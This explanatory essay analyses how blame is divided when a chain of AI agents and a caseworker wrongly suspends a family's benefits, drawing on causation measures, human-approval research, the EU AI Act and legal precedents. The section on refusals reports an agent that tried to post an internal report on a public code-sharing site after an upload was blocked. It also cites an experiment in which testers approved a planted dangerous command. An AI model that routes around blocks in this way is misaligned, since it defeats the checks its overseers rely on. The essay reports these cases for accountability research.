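Privacy is a reason to record less. A complete record of the benefits case would include the family's address, income and suspected fraud, along with the records of the stranger whom the agent confused with them. Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to limit the personal data they keep. Mih and colleagues suggest registering only a hash with the outside service while the company keeps the content. This keeps the family's details from the outside service, but the content can't be recovered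 from the hash if the company deletes it. Reusing a hash across records also makes them easier to link, so the draft recommends separate or encrypted identifiers where nobody needs to link them.

Even a complete record may not explain why an agent did something. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but a language model produces that text in much the same way as its other output, and the text can leave out what caused the decision. The orchestrating agent might write that it was shortening the summary for clarity, when the cause was an instruction to keep summaries under 100 words.

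If an agent wrote that it left out a warning because of a word limit, an investigator can test that explanation by rerunning the step without the limit and checking whether the warning stays in. The investigator needs the exact inputs and the same version of the model, and has to run the step several times because a model can give different outputs for the same input. If the warning stays in only when the limit is removed, that is better evidence of the cause than anything the agent wrote about itself.

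## Measuring how much each step contributed

Rerunning a chain with one step changed can show that the step was a cause of the harm, but not how much of the harm to attribute to it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several measures, which give different results for the benefits case. In simplified form, the family wrongly loses its benefit if at least one of the two data errors occurs, the summary omits the warning, and the caseworker approves.

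### The but-for test

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. In the benefits case, the dropped warning and the approval both pass the test, because preventing either one would have saved the family's benefit. The test misses the two data errors because either one would have been enough on its own.

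Software that looks for causes by correcting one thing at a time has the same weakness. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated an agent that handles payment problems and loses money, often because messages between financial systems arrive late or not at all. Sharma planted known causes in 545 runs. In 70 of them, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of these 70 runs, while searching for the smallest set of faults to repair together identified it in all of them. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so Sharma could repeat each run exactly, which is harder with a real agent.

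### Actual causation

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that handles such cases by letting an investigator change other facts before applying the but-for test. To test whether the merged files were a cause, the investigator first supposes that the register had returned the right address. The family would then lose its benefit if the files were merged and keep it if they were not, so the merged files are a cause. By the same reasoning, the outdated address is also a cause. The Hart and Honoré test that Thompson uses gives the same result.

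Without a limit on which facts the investigator may change, the definition would count too many things as causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw, so the definition would count his throw as a cause even though it didn't break the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a second condition, that the supposed cause must still produce the outcome when the investigator resets any of the events between them to what actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if Suzy doesn't throw and his rock still doesn't hit, the bottle doesn't break, so his throw is not a cause.

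The but-for test can miss a cause when a chain has a backup system. Suppose the city had a second automatic check that would have stopped the family's benefit the next morning if the caseworker had refused. The approval would fail the but-for test because the family would have lost the benefit anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the approval is still a cause, and the second check is not, because it never stopped the benefit.

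The answer also depends on what the investigator includes in the model. Halpern's example is a model of lung cancer that has no variable for smoking and so can never identify smoking as a cause. Sharma found that a method that could change only the agent's own steps blamed the agent for every loss that message faults had caused, a total of $114,383. Correcting the steps it named would have recovered none of that money. In the benefits case, an investigator who models only the six steps of the run cannot find that the integrator's decision to have caseworkers approve from summaries was a cause.

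### Degree of responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this cause alone makes the difference. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before any one vote could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

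In the benefits case, one other fact, the address, has to change before the merged files make a difference, so they score 1/2. The outdated address also scores 1/2. The dropped warning and the approval each made a difference without any other fact changing, so each scores 1.

These scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of the harm. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" may have been a better name. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes be closer to people's intuitions. With that change, the data errors would still score 1/2, but each voter in the unanimous election would drop from 1/6 to 1/32.

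Some evidence suggests that people reason in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility within a group. In later work that Halpern cites, researchers argue that people also consider how many ways a person's action could have become decisive.

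### Degree of blame

A person can be fully responsible in this sense without having any reason to expect harm. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

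Suppose the caseworker thought there was a 5% chance the suspension was wrong. If it was wrong, the approval was decisive and scores 1. If it was right, there was no wrongful suspension to be responsible for, so the approval scores 0. The degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

If blame depends only on what people actually believed, they can reduce it by not looking. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what someone should have known, and their formula works with either set of beliefs. If reading the full file would have raised the caseworker's estimate to 40%, the degree of blame becomes 0.4. The family's lawyer would argue for this higher figure. The caseworker's lawyer could reply that the city supplied a summary so that caseworkers would not have to read the file.

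The result also depends on how the investigator describes the harm. Suppose the integrator believed that each case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a wrongful suspension because a summary had dropped a warning. Its degree of blame for this family's loss is then about 0.001. But over 5,000 independent cases, the chance of at least one such suspension is more than 99%, so its degree of blame for "some family wrongly losing its benefit" is close to 1. This is the same question about foreseeability that divides Matthias and Thompson, and the formula does not settle it.

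### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a single total among everyone who contributed to it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a harm, an analyst considers every order in which the steps could go wrong, one at a time. In each order, the step that completes the harm gets all the credit. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders.

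Four steps can go wrong in 24 orders. The merged files complete the harm only when the dropped warning and the approval come before them and the outdated address comes after. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so the merged files get a share of 1/12, as does the outdated address. The dropped warning and the approval split the other 20 orders equally, so each gets 10/24, or 5/12.

| Step | Passes the but-for test? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
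| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merged files | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Outdated address | No | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Dropped warning | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |
| Approval | Yes | 1 | 5/12 |

Both measures rank the steps the same way, but the approval scores twice as much as a data error on one and five times as much on the other, because they measure different things. The degree of responsibility shows how close a step came to being decisive, so it helps find where one correction would have prevented the harm. Shapley values must add up to 1, so each participant's value depends on how many others there are. For example, the only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the hundred winning voters share the credit for the result, each has a Shapley value of 1/100.

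This makes Shapley values depend on how the investigator divides up the chain. The payment tool also had to work for the benefit to stop. Adding it as a fifth step lowers the caseworker's value from 5/12 to 3/10, although the caseworker did nothing differently. The tool also receives 3/10, although nobody would blame it.

Grouping steps by company changes the results too. Suppose the integrator built both the agent that merged the files and the agent that wrote the summary. If the investigator treats the integrator as one participant that makes either both mistakes or neither, the outdated address never makes a difference. The integrator and the caseworker then get 1/2 each, and whoever runs the register gets nothing. Halpern finds the same effect in elections where one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. The voter with 3 votes has a degree of responsibility of 0 if the other voter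 must cast all 8 together, and 1/2 if the other voter can split them.

Another objection is that most of the 24 orders could never happen, because the caseworker can't approve a summary that nobody has written. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's contribution depends on the order that the workflow imposes. But keeping only the realistic orders makes the result worse here, because the approval always comes last, completes the harm and gets a value of 1. The caseworker would take all the blame for acting last, much like a moral crumple zone.

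Researchers have begun to estimate Shapley values for language-model agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that returns to a step in a recorded run, has the same model choose again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times to measure how often the harm still occurs. When a harm needs two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so testing the steps separately makes each look fully responsible, and the effects add up to about 2. Shapley values average each step's effect over different combinations of steps, which splits the responsibility equally between the two mistakes. In an artificial example with two mistakes and one irrelevant step, the program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples with known answers and simulated tools.

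The method needs a log detailed enough to restart the run at each step. Four steps give 16 combinations to run, while 20 give over a million, so programs have to rely on samples for longer runs. A person's decision is also difficult to rerun, since a caseworker who has heard about the eviction will not read the summary the same way again.

### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording responsibility in a three-dimensional table (a tensor) whose dimensions are the party, the harm and the kind of responsibility. One entry might be the vendor's responsibility for the eviction under technical standards. The paper covers eight kinds, including legal, moral, regulatory and professional responsibility.

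To find a party's overall share of responsibility for a harm, Hu and colleagues combine two things:

- **Contribution** is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if the party's relevant decisions were removed and everything else stayed the same.
- **Foreseeability** is 1 if a reasonably informed actor in the party's role should have anticipated the harm, and 0 otherwise. A company therefore can't escape by failing to test its product.

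Each party's share is proportional to the product of the two. Whatever the parties don't account for becomes "residual institutional responsibility". It falls on institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification, monitoring or a compensation scheme, but didn't.

Contribution here is a but-for difference, so it has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the benefits case, whoever runs the register contributes 0, because removing the outdated address would not have changed the outcome. Hu and colleagues' rule that no party can escape responsibility for a foreseeable contribution only covers contributions above 0. Calculating a Shapley value for each step would fix this by giving the outdated address a contribution of 1/12.

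The size of the residual is also unclear. The rules fix the parties' shares relative to one another and require the shares and the residual to add up to 1, so the parties could together bear 90% of the responsibility, or 10%.

The overall share is also a weighted average of the entries for the different kinds of responsibility, and someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the caseworker's entry is 0.1 for law and 0.6 for professionalism, and only these two kinds matter. The caseworker's share is 0.35 with equal weights, but 0.2 if law gets 80% of the weight. Hu and colleagues want each field to set its own weights and record them before anything goes wrong. They see disagreement over the weights as useful because it makes the value choices explicit.

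So far the proposal is mostly a framework. Its experiments tested whether software can predict from the early part of a run that an agent will fail, and the software did much better than chance. The experiments did not test whether the shares of responsibility are right. In the paper's worked example, an agent browsing the web makes a misdirected search. Hu and colleagues attribute the mistake to the developer of the search skill, for not specifying the skill's limits, but they give no numbers for anyone's share.

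### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* argues that for some systems no division of responsibility can be fair. It models a system as a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two scores gives the agent's compound autonomy.

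The paper sets four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

1. Only participants who affected the outcome get a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one participant's share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent, as when an agent adapts to a reviewer's decisions while the reviewer responds to the agent. Let n be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in these loops. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, the four conditions can't all hold. The threshold is 0.5 for two participants, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

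The proof has three main steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so by the first condition nobody else can have a share.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each participant has to predict at least one AI agent that is partly unpredictable. The paper concludes that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, which by the second condition also limits their share.
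3. The n shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Above the threshold this is less than 1, which contradicts the fourth condition.

In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. Redesigning the system to remove the loop helps, but better logs or audits don't unless they also make the agents less autonomous. The benefits case has no loop, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It would have one if the scoring system learned from the caseworker's approvals and the caseworker relied on its scores.

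The second step has a gap, because people can predict an outcome without being able to predict the agent's reasoning. If a system wrongly suspends benefits in nine cases out of ten, everyone involved can foresee that a case has about a 90% chance of ending in a wrongful suspension, however opaque the agents are.

The second condition causes problems even without AI. If three engineers all know that their joint design has a 1% chance of failing, each can be assigned at most 1% of the responsibility for a failure, which leaves 97% unassigned. *The Accountability Horizon* claims that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but its proof assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is usually false for rare accidents. The impossibility therefore comes more from limiting each share to a probability than from the autonomy of AI agents.

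The paper also reports simulations of 3,000 randomly generated systems, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. The simulations check that the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured compound autonomy in a deployed system, and the paper calls doing so the most useful next step.

### Liability without a responsible mind

The law often breaks the theorem's conditions deliberately. An employer can owe compensation for a crash caused by its driver, even if no manager could have foreseen that crash. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) traces this approach to Roman law, which held masters liable for the business dealings of people they had enslaved. Companies can likewise be liable although they have no mind. In all these cases, the law holds someone liable because of their relationship to whoever caused the harm, regardless of whether their share matches what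 they foresaw.

The law doesn't always require shares that add up to 1. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of several liable parties. Chockler and Halpern give the example of Suzy and Billy breaking a $100 bottle together when Billy has no money. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but Suzy may have to pay the full $100. *The Accountability Horizon* treats this doctrine as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability it recommends above the threshold.

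The theorem therefore limits one way of dividing moral responsibility, but it does not show that victims of autonomous agents must go without compensation. It is even less relevant to accountability in the sense of a duty to explain, because a court or an ombudsman can require the city to explain the whole suspension without first working out anyone's share of the responsibility.

Mukherjee and Chang argue, however, that existing American doctrines could leave nobody liable when AI agents cause harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because the law treats them as property. The user gave a harmless instruction and did not know about the copying, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts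 map the chain of causes and use evidence about the agent, such as its goals and safety features, to judge how culpable the people behind it were.

### Value judgments in the measures

Anyone who uses these measures also has to decide what counts as normal behaviour. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash. People call the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but they blame the circumstances if it met the standard and broke under extreme force. An approval made in 40 seconds requires the same kind of judgement. The abnormal event was the caseworker's haste if city rules required caseworkers to open the full file, but it was the managers' target if they expected 90 approvals an hour.

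Another choice is whether to hold people responsible for what they pass on or for what they accept. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, favours the second, arguing that the recipient of a handoff is free to refuse it. The vendor would then answer for accepting bad data, the integrator for accepting the score and the caseworker for accepting the summary. This gives everyone a reason to check what they receive, but it is hard on the caseworker, who had no way of seeing that a warning was missing.

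Most people would not divide blame by a formula. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews research showing that people rate deliberate and foreseeable human acts as more causal than unintended acts or physical events. Findings about AI are mixed. Participants assigned more responsibility to the AI than to the human in some studies, about the same in others, and less in one study of a farming robot.

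People also separate blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A single score for each participant can't represent both judgments, so a city that calculated these scores would still have to decide whether to use them for discipline, compensation or redesigning the chain.

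## What a human approval establishes

The caseworker's approval is the easiest step in the benefits case to find in the records because it has a name and a time on it. The city could cite it as proof that a person made the decision. How much it proves depends on what the caseworker saw, what they could check in 40 seconds, whether they could refuse without a penalty, and what would have happened after a refusal.

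### Seeing, checking and refusing

The caseworker saw a summary without the low-confidence warning, so reading it more slowly would not have helped. *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority* (Drapeau, 2026) gives a similar example from drug manufacturing. An agent searches ten years of quality records and returns five that look relevant. A reviewer can assess those five competently and never learn that the agent left out a sixth that mattered more.

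*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares the rate at which a system produces decisions that need approval (G) with the rate at which a person can properly verify them (H). A caseworker who spends 40 seconds on each case approves 90 an hour. If reading a full file takes ten minutes, the caseworker can verify only six an hour, so G is 15 times H. Adding agents can raise G quickly, but H barely grows unless the city hires more caseworkers.

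Romanchuk and Bondar write mainly about software, where reviewers short of time approve changes without reading the code because the automatic tests passed. They argue that adding more tests makes this worse, because reviewers then look at more test results instead of the code. They have no data on how far the rate at which agents generate decisions (G) must exceed the human capacity to verify them (H) before real checking stops.

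A caseworker who is allowed to refuse may still face extra work, a missed target or an awkward talk with a manager for doing so. Even a small burden can matter. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports an experiment in which managers checked documents. In the control group, 98% asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly.

A refusal also has to stop the action. Agents often look for another route when something blocks them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to post it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check stopped it. In the benefits case, a refusal would achieve little if the orchestrating agent could reword the summary and send it to another caseworker.

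### What the signature proves

A signature proves only that the caseworker consented. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that the record looks the same whether the reviewer studied the case or just clicked. An investigator needs other evidence, such as whether the caseworker opened the full file and how often they refuse to approve a suspension. Even a very low refusal rate is ambiguous, because most of the suspensions may have been correct.

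Romanchuk and Bondar say there is a "responsibility vacuum" when a decision goes ahead even though nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They use "capacity" to mean enough time, attention and access to the original material. The benefits case fits this definition if caseworkers had no time to open the file.

But the responsibility vacuum only concerns individual decisions. Whoever set the pace of 90 approvals an hour had authority over that pace and plenty of time to think about it. Romanchuk and Bondar's own remedy is to make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or for the system.

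### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than is justified. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that researchers had documented it in aviation long before language models existed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike automation bias, which can affect the first case of the day, fatigue builds up with repetition.

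Some of the best data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests. That alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't simply agree to everything. A plan is easier to understand than a command, though people may also reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

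Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

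The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also published the results to justify making the automatic check the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval shows. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that people approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the rest. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then

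(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089.

The approval has lowered the risk from 1% to 0.89%. A reviewer who caught 90% of the dangerous commands would have lowered it to about 0.1%. The estimate mixes testers with ordinary users, but it shows that an approval can be weak evidence of safety when the reviewer misses most of the problems.

### Who approvers think is responsible

What an organisation calls its AI can also affect how carefully people check its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that Krass describes and reported it in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They gave 1,261 managers in human resources and finance a set of documents with planted errors to review and sign off. Each manager had 20 minutes for five documents, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Some were told that the documents came from an AI tool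 they had used, some from an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and the rest from a human employee.

Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to the main results. It did matter for the 23% of managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In this group, the "AI employee" label had these effects compared with the "AI tool" label:

| Measure | Change |
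| --- | --- |
| Errors caught | Down 7 percentage points (about 16%) |
| Requests for another review | Up 22 percentage points (about 44%) |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to the AI system | Up about 8 percentage points |

The first row also implies that managers in this group caught fewer than half of the errors even when they thought a tool had written the documents.

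The group had only about 290 people, divided among three labels. They were also more likely to work for large firms and in technology or finance, so the effect may not appear elsewhere. If it is real, it creates a problem that Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge". Managers feel the AI is partly responsible, but nobody can discipline an AI, so in practice the responsibility stays with people.

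### The moral crumple zone

Outsiders may instead put too much of the blame on the person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the indicator the operators relied on suggested there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. The operators' mistakes made the accident worse. But the press focused on "human error", although designers had left out the gauge and managers had ignored earlier problems with clogged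 filters.

People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks it helped that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient reported pain.

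Like the Therac-25 technician, the caseworker saw no sign of the error on the screen. But if a newspaper reported the eviction the next day, the 40-second approval might be the only detail available, and it would look damning. Finding out why the screen showed no warning would take much longer.

Elish's article is about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability, and it doesn't show that operators are innocent. A caseworker who rushed their work to leave early would deserve some blame even if the city used them to deflect blame from itself.

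### Workers who must defend AI decisions

For some workers, answering for an AI system is a routine part of the job. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, and found that AI systems had three different roles:

- **Assistant:** the system makes suggestions, and the worker decides and answers for the decision. Doctors used AI this way.
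- **Arbiter:** the system decides, and the worker explains the decision to the person affected. Bankers had to do this with automated loan decisions.
- **Manager:** the system's output is the default, and the worker has to justify departing from it. This happened in scheduling and recruitment.

Lee and colleagues call a worker who has to explain an arbiter's decisions an "explainer-of-record". Two bank branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. A recruiting director whose company treated AI recommendations as the default said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

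The AI in the benefits case is officially the caseworker's assistant, but it is closer to a manager if the caseworker has to write a justification for every refusal and none for an approval. The interviews cannot show how common this is, and because each role came from a different sector, some of the differences between roles may be due to the sector.

*Let me explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karacic, 2025) studied experts in banking, biotechnology and recruitment who could not overrule AI decisions but had to present them to clients. Some experts kept their authority and others lost it, depending partly on whether they had chances to learn. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that when workers could not learn from the people they dealt with, having to explain a decision tended to become pressure to accept it.

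People remain responsible under Thompson's test for what they caused and could have foreseen, however many steps follow. SmarterArticles also describes a conceptual framework from the journal *Digital Society*, the "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away over the steps of an agent workflow. This may describe how people in the chain feel, because everyone relies on someone else's work and nobody feels that they made the decision. They lose their sense of being responsible but are still responsible, and the caseworker at the end may then get all the blame.

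### The case for a named approver

A good argument for naming an approver anyway is that people check more carefully if they will have to answer for the result. Wiles and colleagues cite older research showing that people put more effort into a judgement when they expect someone to evaluate it. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and also holding the developers and the deploying company responsible.

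But this incentive works only if the approver can act on it. If the caseworker can't see the warning, they won't find it by trying harder. Even a worried caseworker may still approve if refusing would bring more trouble than approving.

The approver also needs to know what someone will check. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command. A city could tell its caseworkers that a colleague will re-examine a random sample of approvals against the full files. That warning would give them a more specific incentive than having their names in the log.

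Fear of blame can also encourage people not to look. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people used an AI system's predictions to help decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. They avoided examining the system's reasons when those reasons caused moral discomfort. Caseworkers would have a similar incentive to leave a file closed if the city blamed them only for what they knew.

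### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. The Act also puts this duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes, while the deployer controls others, such as the workload. In the benefits case, the integrator could add a notice about automation bias to the approval screen while the city still expected 90 approvals an hour.

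The city would also have duties under Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The family could argue that a caseworker with 40 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, but the Act doesn't set a minimum time.

It is also hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often unclear. The benefits case is unusually easy because the file contained another person's data. In many real cases, two careful caseworkers could reach different judgements.

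Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, including those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to such systems from August 2026. According to AIhub, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028.

### The FDA warning letter

Regulators can act under existing rules. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner told inspectors that the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records.

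The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) told the owner that failing to review these documents violated an existing rule on the duties of a drug maker's quality unit. The company had also sold drugs without first validating its production process, which the law requires. The owner replied that they did not know about this requirement because the AI agent "never told" them. The FDA recorded this as an example of overreliance on AI.

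The company had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and approve the agents' output. As Drapeau notes, the quality unit has the legal authority to reject procedures and products, so its reviewers can refuse approval.

The FDA held the company responsible rather than the agent or an individual reviewer. It also told the owner that the company is responsible for the quality of its drugs even when a contractor makes them. A regulator that took this view would be unlikely to excuse a city that blamed an integrator for a bad summary.

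The case is a limited precedent. AI was only one of many problems at Purolea, where inspectors also found insects and filth. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. Purolea had failed to review the documents properly, so the FDA did not have to decide whether a 40-second review would have been enough.

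### When an approval should shift responsibility

An approval should make the approver responsible for an error only if they had a fair chance to catch it and stop the action. A city could test this with five conditions:

| Condition | How to test it | The 40-second approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The approver sees the information that matters. | Compare the approval screen with the agents' records. | Not met, because the summary left out the warning. |
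| The approver has time to check. | Time careful caseworkers as they read full files. | Not met if a file takes ten minutes and the target is 90 cases an hour. |
| Careful approvers catch this kind of error. | Add fake cases with known errors and count how many caseworkers refuse. | Probably not met, because nobody can spot a missing warning from the summary alone. |
| Refusing costs the approver no more than approving. | Compare the extra work, explanations and missed targets that follow each choice. | Unknown without the city's rules and targets. |
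| A refusal stops the action. | Refuse some test cases and see what the system does next. | Met if the agent can't send the case to someone else. |

If one of these conditions fails, responsibility stays with whoever could have fixed it. The integrator answers for a summary that drops warnings, and the city answers for a target that leaves the caseworker no time to read. This gives both a reason to improve the approval step, which they would mostly lack if any signature moved the blame to the caseworker.

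Meeting all five conditions would not clear everyone else of responsibility. The vendor would still answer for its score and the integrator for its agents, because a later check does not undo an earlier mistake. The conditions also concern blame, not compensation, since the city's liability as deployer is a separate legal question. A similar problem arises in EU law when an EU institution endorses a draft that a national authority prepared.

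On these facts, the caseworker deserves little of the blame for the eviction. They would deserve more if they had known that the summaries often left out warnings and had not reported it. They would also deserve more if the city had given them ten minutes per case and required them to open the full file, and they had still approved the suspension in 40 seconds.

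## Which step counts as the decision under EU law

A court reviewing an official decision first has to work out which act was the decision. In the benefits case, it could be the fraud score, the draft suspension or the caseworker's approval. EU courts have faced this problem for decades because several offices often work on a matter before anyone receives a final answer. *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (2025), an independent opinion given to the Court of Justice before the judges rule, says composite procedures make it hard to identify which of the many acts people can challenge and then to find the right court. The rule on which act to challenge goes back to a 1981 dispute between IBM and the European Commission.

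### The action for annulment

In an action for annulment, someone asks the EU courts to declare an act of an EU body void. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs these actions. A company or private person sues in the General Court and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Together the two courts form the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A successful action voids the act, but compensation requires a separate claim.

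Before the judges consider whether the EU body broke the law, they check whether they can hear the case. The act must be challengeable, meaning it has binding legal effects, and the applicant must sue within two months. An applicant who is not the addressee normally also has to show that the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them. If the case fails any of these tests, the judges dismiss it as inadmissible.

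Individual concern means, roughly, that the act singles out the applicant, which is usually easy to show when the act deals with one company's conduct. In staged procedures, most of the difficulty is in showing binding effect and direct concern.

### IBM v Commission

In December 1980 the Commission told IBM that it had opened competition proceedings. It suspected IBM of abusing a dominant position in computers, partly by supplying memory and basic software with its processors without pricing them separately, and partly by withholding technical details that makers of compatible equipment needed. The letter came with a statement of objections, which sets out the charges so that a company can answer them. The statement ran to 1,150 pages including appendices, according to the Advocate General's opinion on lagen.nu.

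IBM sued in March 1981 instead of waiting for the outcome. It argued that the statement was too unclear to defend against and that the commissioners had not approved the proceedings together, as the law required. It also argued that the Commission should have stayed out of conduct that was mostly outside Europe and already before American courts. If IBM was right, the procedure was unlawful from the start, and a victory at the end would come too late to spare IBM from going through it.

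In *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981), the CJEU dismissed the action as inadmissible without ruling on those arguments. It held that an act is challengeable if its binding legal effects bring about "a distinct change" in the applicant's legal position. The form of the act makes no difference in principle, so an ordinary letter can qualify. In a procedure with several stages, however, people can normally challenge only the act that definitively fixes the authority's position at the end. Earlier provisional steps are preparatory acts, and the applicant can raise their defects when challenging the final decision.

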